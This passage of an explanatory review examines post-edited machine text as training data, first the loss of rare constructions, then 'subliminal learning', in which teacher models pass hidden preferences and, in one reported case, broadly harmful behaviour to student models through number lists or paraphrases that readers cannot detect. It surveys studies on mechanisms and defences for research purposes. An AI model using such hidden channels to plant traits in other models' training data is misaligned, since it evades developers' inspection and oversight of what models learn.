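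An editor who passes any acceptable text is probably closer to publication that reflects what is typical, while one rewarded for originality is closer to publication that rewards novelty. But Riis's drift is milder than the problem post-editors face. In the model, a rare form is as likely to become more common as less common in expectation, whereas a real system can underuse the form in every batch, making the loss systematic.

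### Restoring a rare form and removing a common one

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how hard it is to reverse such a loss. Suppose a construction fills 1% of word positions in human text but only 0.2% in machine text. Editors rewrite 10% of positions, chosen for reasons that have nothing to do with this construction. The other 90% still have it at 0.2%, which contributes 0.18 percentage points. To bring the whole text back to 1%, the editors would have to supply the other 0.82 points from a tenth of the text:

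required rate in rewritten positions = (1% − 0.9 × 0.2%) ÷ 0.1 = 8.2%

That is more than eight times the rate at which people normally use the construction.

Suppose another construction is overused in machine text, with a rate of 1% compared with 0.1% in human text. Editors can restore the human rate by removing nine in ten occurrences, which would take 9,000 of the 100,000 changes they make anyway in a million words.

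| | Underused construction | Overused construction |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in human text | 1% | 0.1% |
| Rate in machine text | 0.2% | 1% |
| Rate if editors ignore it and write as usual | 0.28% | 0.91% |
| What would restore the human rate | Using it in 8.2% of rewritten positions | Removing nine in ten occurrences |

If editors pay no attention to either overused or missing constructions, editing closes 10% of the gap in both cases. Once they pay attention, they can delete an overused phrase they have learned to recognise, but nothing in the text shows them where a construction is missing.

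The calculation also suggests that, for this construction, a draft with 10% of its positions rewritten should count in a training mixture as 90% machine text and 10% human text. A developer who labels the whole draft "human" would overestimate the human share tenfold. The equivalence is rough, since priming may keep editors below their usual rate, and scattered human words don't make a human document with its own structure and subject.

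Repeated training makes the construction rarer, but editing limits the decline. Suppose each new model uses the construction at a fifth of the rate in its training data, and editors again rewrite 10% of each draft at the human rate. The rate in the edited text falls from 1% to 0.28%, then to 0.15%, and settles at about 0.12%. Without editors, it would fall to 0.2%, 0.04% and 0.008%, and continue toward zero. Under these assumptions, editing keeps the construction from disappearing but leaves it at about an eighth of its human rate.

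Developers who score synthetic texts one at a time can similarly miss how the texts affect a model as a group. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, built groups of synthetic texts that looked equally useful when they averaged each text's effect on a model, but that covered different numbers of topics. The effect of training on a whole group varied widely. They then continued pretraining a 400-million-parameter model on groups chosen in different ways. Its scores on open-ended tasks improved by 16.9% when they chose by the effect of the whole group, 6.3% by individual scores, and 4.7% at random.

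The equivalent for post-editing would be to compare a large sample of drafts with human text before editing starts, and give editors a list of what is missing and what is overused. They could then look for places where a missing construction fits. But at the rates in this example, they would have to use it so often that the rewritten passages would read strangely, and adding text that people wrote from scratch would be easier.

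## Hidden traits in generated text that an editor cannot see

An editor can check text for overused phrases, but generated text can also affect a model through properties that nobody can recognise by reading. If one model is told to love owls and writes sequences of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers may start to name the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

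*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love an animal, then have it continue short lists such as "192, 437, 362, 144, 711". Software discards answers that contain anything but numbers. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, then trains on the lists and their continuations without seeing the instruction. In one of Cloud and colleagues' tests, students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before training. Students also picked up broadly harmful behaviour from teachers that had it.

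A hidden trait is a machine artifact, but readers can't see it as they can see overuse of em dashes. Comparing the text's word frequencies with those of human text wouldn't reveal which trait it is either.

### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depends on the teacher and student having the same base model. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the two models share a starting point, one small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about (summarised in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*).

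The reasoning is short for a student that learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. If the teacher's weights differ only slightly from the base model's, then:

movement towards the teacher ∝ sum of (teacher's output − base model's output)²

Squares can't be negative, so training on any output either moves the student towards the teacher or has no effect. This isn't guaranteed for a student with a different base model, because a change in its weights affects its outputs differently.

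Some transfer happens between different models. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million number sequences, which a Qwen model told to love cats had written. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student named them in a few percent.

The risk from post-edited text therefore depends on who trains on it. When a company fine-tunes its chatbot on users' corrections of that chatbot's drafts, the model that wrote the drafts and the model being trained share a base model. They usually don't if the drafts came from another company's model.

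### A biased model as the paraphraser

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary English, which is closer to what an editor would work on than number sequences are. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, 1,000 hostile to dolphins and 1,000 hostile to eagles. GPT-4.1 nano, told to love a particular animal, then paraphrased the sentences under strict instructions to preserve their meaning. For comparison, it also paraphrased them without being told to love anything.

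A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. For the sentences unrelated to animals, they also removed paraphrases containing words linked to the animal, such as "ocean" or "swim" for dolphins. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked each copy 50 questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times. The table shows how much more often these copies named the animal if the paraphraser had been told to love it.

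| Animal | Sentences unrelated to animals | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | – |

A paraphrasing model's preference for dolphins passed to student models even when the sentences it paraphrased insulted dolphins. Students trained on its paraphrases named dolphins 52.5% of the time, compared with 34.4% for students trained on a neutral model's paraphrases.

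A few paraphrases softened or reversed the insults. One sentence said that ecosystems would benefit from "reallocating dolphin budgets", but its paraphrase recommended "redirecting funds towards dolphins". A further check found such changes in only 0.3% of the accepted dolphin paraphrases, too few to be a likely cause. The researchers read the flagged paraphrases but did not have people verify the rest.

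The wording differed slightly across the whole collection. In paraphrases of sentences unrelated to animals, the dolphin-loving model used "your" 21 times and "enjoy" 8 times, compared with 2 and 1 for the neutral model. Differences of this size are bound to appear by chance among thousands of words, so they may have nothing to do with dolphins, and nobody could infer a love of dolphins from them.

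This experiment is limited as evidence about post-editing because the biased model wrote last and chose the final wording of every sentence, which in post-editing the editor does. Checking the meaning of a text doesn't catch the trait, so an editor who finds a draft accurate and leaves it alone won't catch it either. The results don't show whether the trait survives when a different writer rewords the text.

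### When someone else does the rewriting

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested rewording only the prompts, and Gisler and colleagues report that this weakened the transfer. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, reworded the prompts for worked solutions to maths problems, written by models told to love an animal. Students still acquired the preference in many of the tests. Neither study resembles editing a draft, because both left the teacher's text unchanged.

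*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing post-editing. A model told to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to everyday requests, and a different model reworded every answer. Averaged over four such targets, two versions of GPT-4.1 named the favoured thing 58% of the time after training on the original answers and 36% of the time after training on the reworded ones. Models trained on an unbiased model's answers almost never named it, so rewording removed about 39% of the effect.

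Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems too pessimistic for an average drop of more than a third. But that average is rough, because the results for single targets ranged from a drop of three quarters to an increase. The average drop is also disappointing for a process that reworded every answer, since most post-editors leave much of the draft unchanged.

The study doesn't report an edit rate, but its examples suggest why part of the effect survived. Asked for three things people forget when planning a party, the first model answered "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." The second model changed this to "Bags of ice. Trash bags. Extension cords.", replacing the British term "bin liners" but keeping the same three items.

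These answers probably passed on the preference partly through faint hints in their meaning. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the answers meant to favour Catholicism. When they generated new data and filtered it with a different model that was more likely to reject such answers, student models in one setup named Catholicism about half as often. The preference had also passed easily between unrelated models, which fits hints in the text better than a signal that depends on a shared base model.

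A careful human editor might notice hints like these, especially after reading many answers, so the 39% is weak evidence about a trait that leaves no hints. There appears to be no published test in which a different writer reworded text that carries only such a trait.

### A steering vector or a side effect of LoRA

Researchers disagree about how subliminal learning works, which makes it harder to predict what editing would do. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute it to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. In their account, the instruction to love cats affects the teacher much as adding such a vector would, and the student learns a similar vector because it helps to predict the teacher's text. This account addresses a case that the theorem does not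 cover. The theorem concerns teachers whose weights have changed, but a teacher that has only received an instruction has the same weights as the student.

When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Undoing the corresponding change in the trained student removed more than half of the preference. The account also explains why some traits don't transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector to an untrained model did not make it name the animal, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either. A vector from one model did not reliably help predict another model's text, which would explain why a shared base model matters. The researchers found the same mechanism in paraphrased text.

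Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, instead attribute the effect to the training method. LoRA fine-tuning keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how many independent directions the change to the weights can have. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model named wolves 50% of the time when given the same system prompt as in training, and 13% of the time without it.

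Newer results by Feng and colleagues contradict the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With about 26,000 number sequences, a student with the lowest rank named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with a million sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, a student with all its weights trained named owls 86% of the time. LoRA therefore lets the effect appear with less data but isn't necessary for it. These results don't refute the finding about context, because Feng and colleagues used the same default system prompt in training and testing.

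### What partial editing might remove

The effect of editing depends partly on how the trait's signal is spread through the data. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure how strongly a text favours a trait by comparing how likely a model is to write it with and without the biased instruction:

preference gap = log P(text, given the biased instruction) − average log P(text, given neutral instructions)

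Text by a biased teacher has a positive gap on average, although individual texts can have a negative one. A single text's gap barely predicted how far training on it moved the student towards the trait (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). Over 200 training steps on texts with similar gaps, the correlation rose to 0.77 to 0.85. The trait therefore builds up from many weak signals, and inspecting texts one at a time is unlikely to reveal it.

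The signal may be in only a few places in each text. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to a small set of tokens, at points where teachers with different biases would continue the text differently. Nief and colleagues report that excluding these tokens from training eliminated the effect. An editor who knows which words to change may therefore need to change very little.

Human editors don't know which tokens reveal a hidden trait. If a text has five such tokens and an editor replaces 10% of all tokens for unrelated reasons, the chance that all five survive is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Editing might remove more of the trait than this suggests, because a change early in a sentence alters the context of everything after it, and a word that revealed the trait in the original context may not reveal it in the new one.

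If the steering-vector account is right, editing probably weakens the trait roughly in proportion to how much of the signal the editor replaces. Each word the teacher chose can still push the student slightly towards the trait, while the editor's words should push in no consistent direction. A larger dataset could make up for the weaker signal, since Feng and colleagues found that more unique examples strengthened the transfer.

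If Nief and colleagues are right about context, the training setup could matter more than the editing. The same edited drafts might pass on a trait under one system prompt and show no sign of it under another. A developer who trains all of a model's weights on a few thousand drafts might see no transfer even without any editing.

One experiment offers indirect support for a gradual effect. Feng and colleagues took answers from a model biased towards Ronald Reagan and replaced some with clean answers to the same prompts. The preference weakened, and it disappeared when the biased share was small enough. But they replaced whole answers, whereas a post-editor usually leaves some of the machine's words in every text. The biased answers may also have contained hints that a reader could find.

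Changing how the model trains may be more reliable than changing the text. Yanagisawa and colleagues penalised the student model for departing from the base model's predictions, most heavily at the start of training. In the maths experiments, this cut the average rise in the probability of naming the animal from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9, and the students improved at maths almost as much as without the penalty. But Feng and colleagues found that penalising large changes to the weights made the transfer stronger.

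Nobody appears to have tested human editing as a remedy. The defences that Egan and colleagues survey all change the training, the prompts or the model. Draganov and colleagues say they did not formally test whether human reviewers could find patterns that their filters missed.

The paraphrases by Gisler and colleagues would be a good starting point for such a test. People could edit the 10,000 paraphrases from the model with a preference for dolphins and the 10,000 from the neutral model, and the researchers could then train students on the edited and unedited versions of both sets. At one minute per sentence, the editing would take about 330 hours. The researchers could record the edit rate to see how much rewriting it takes to weaken the preference. For the from-scratch baseline, people could write another set of paraphrases without seeing either model's version.
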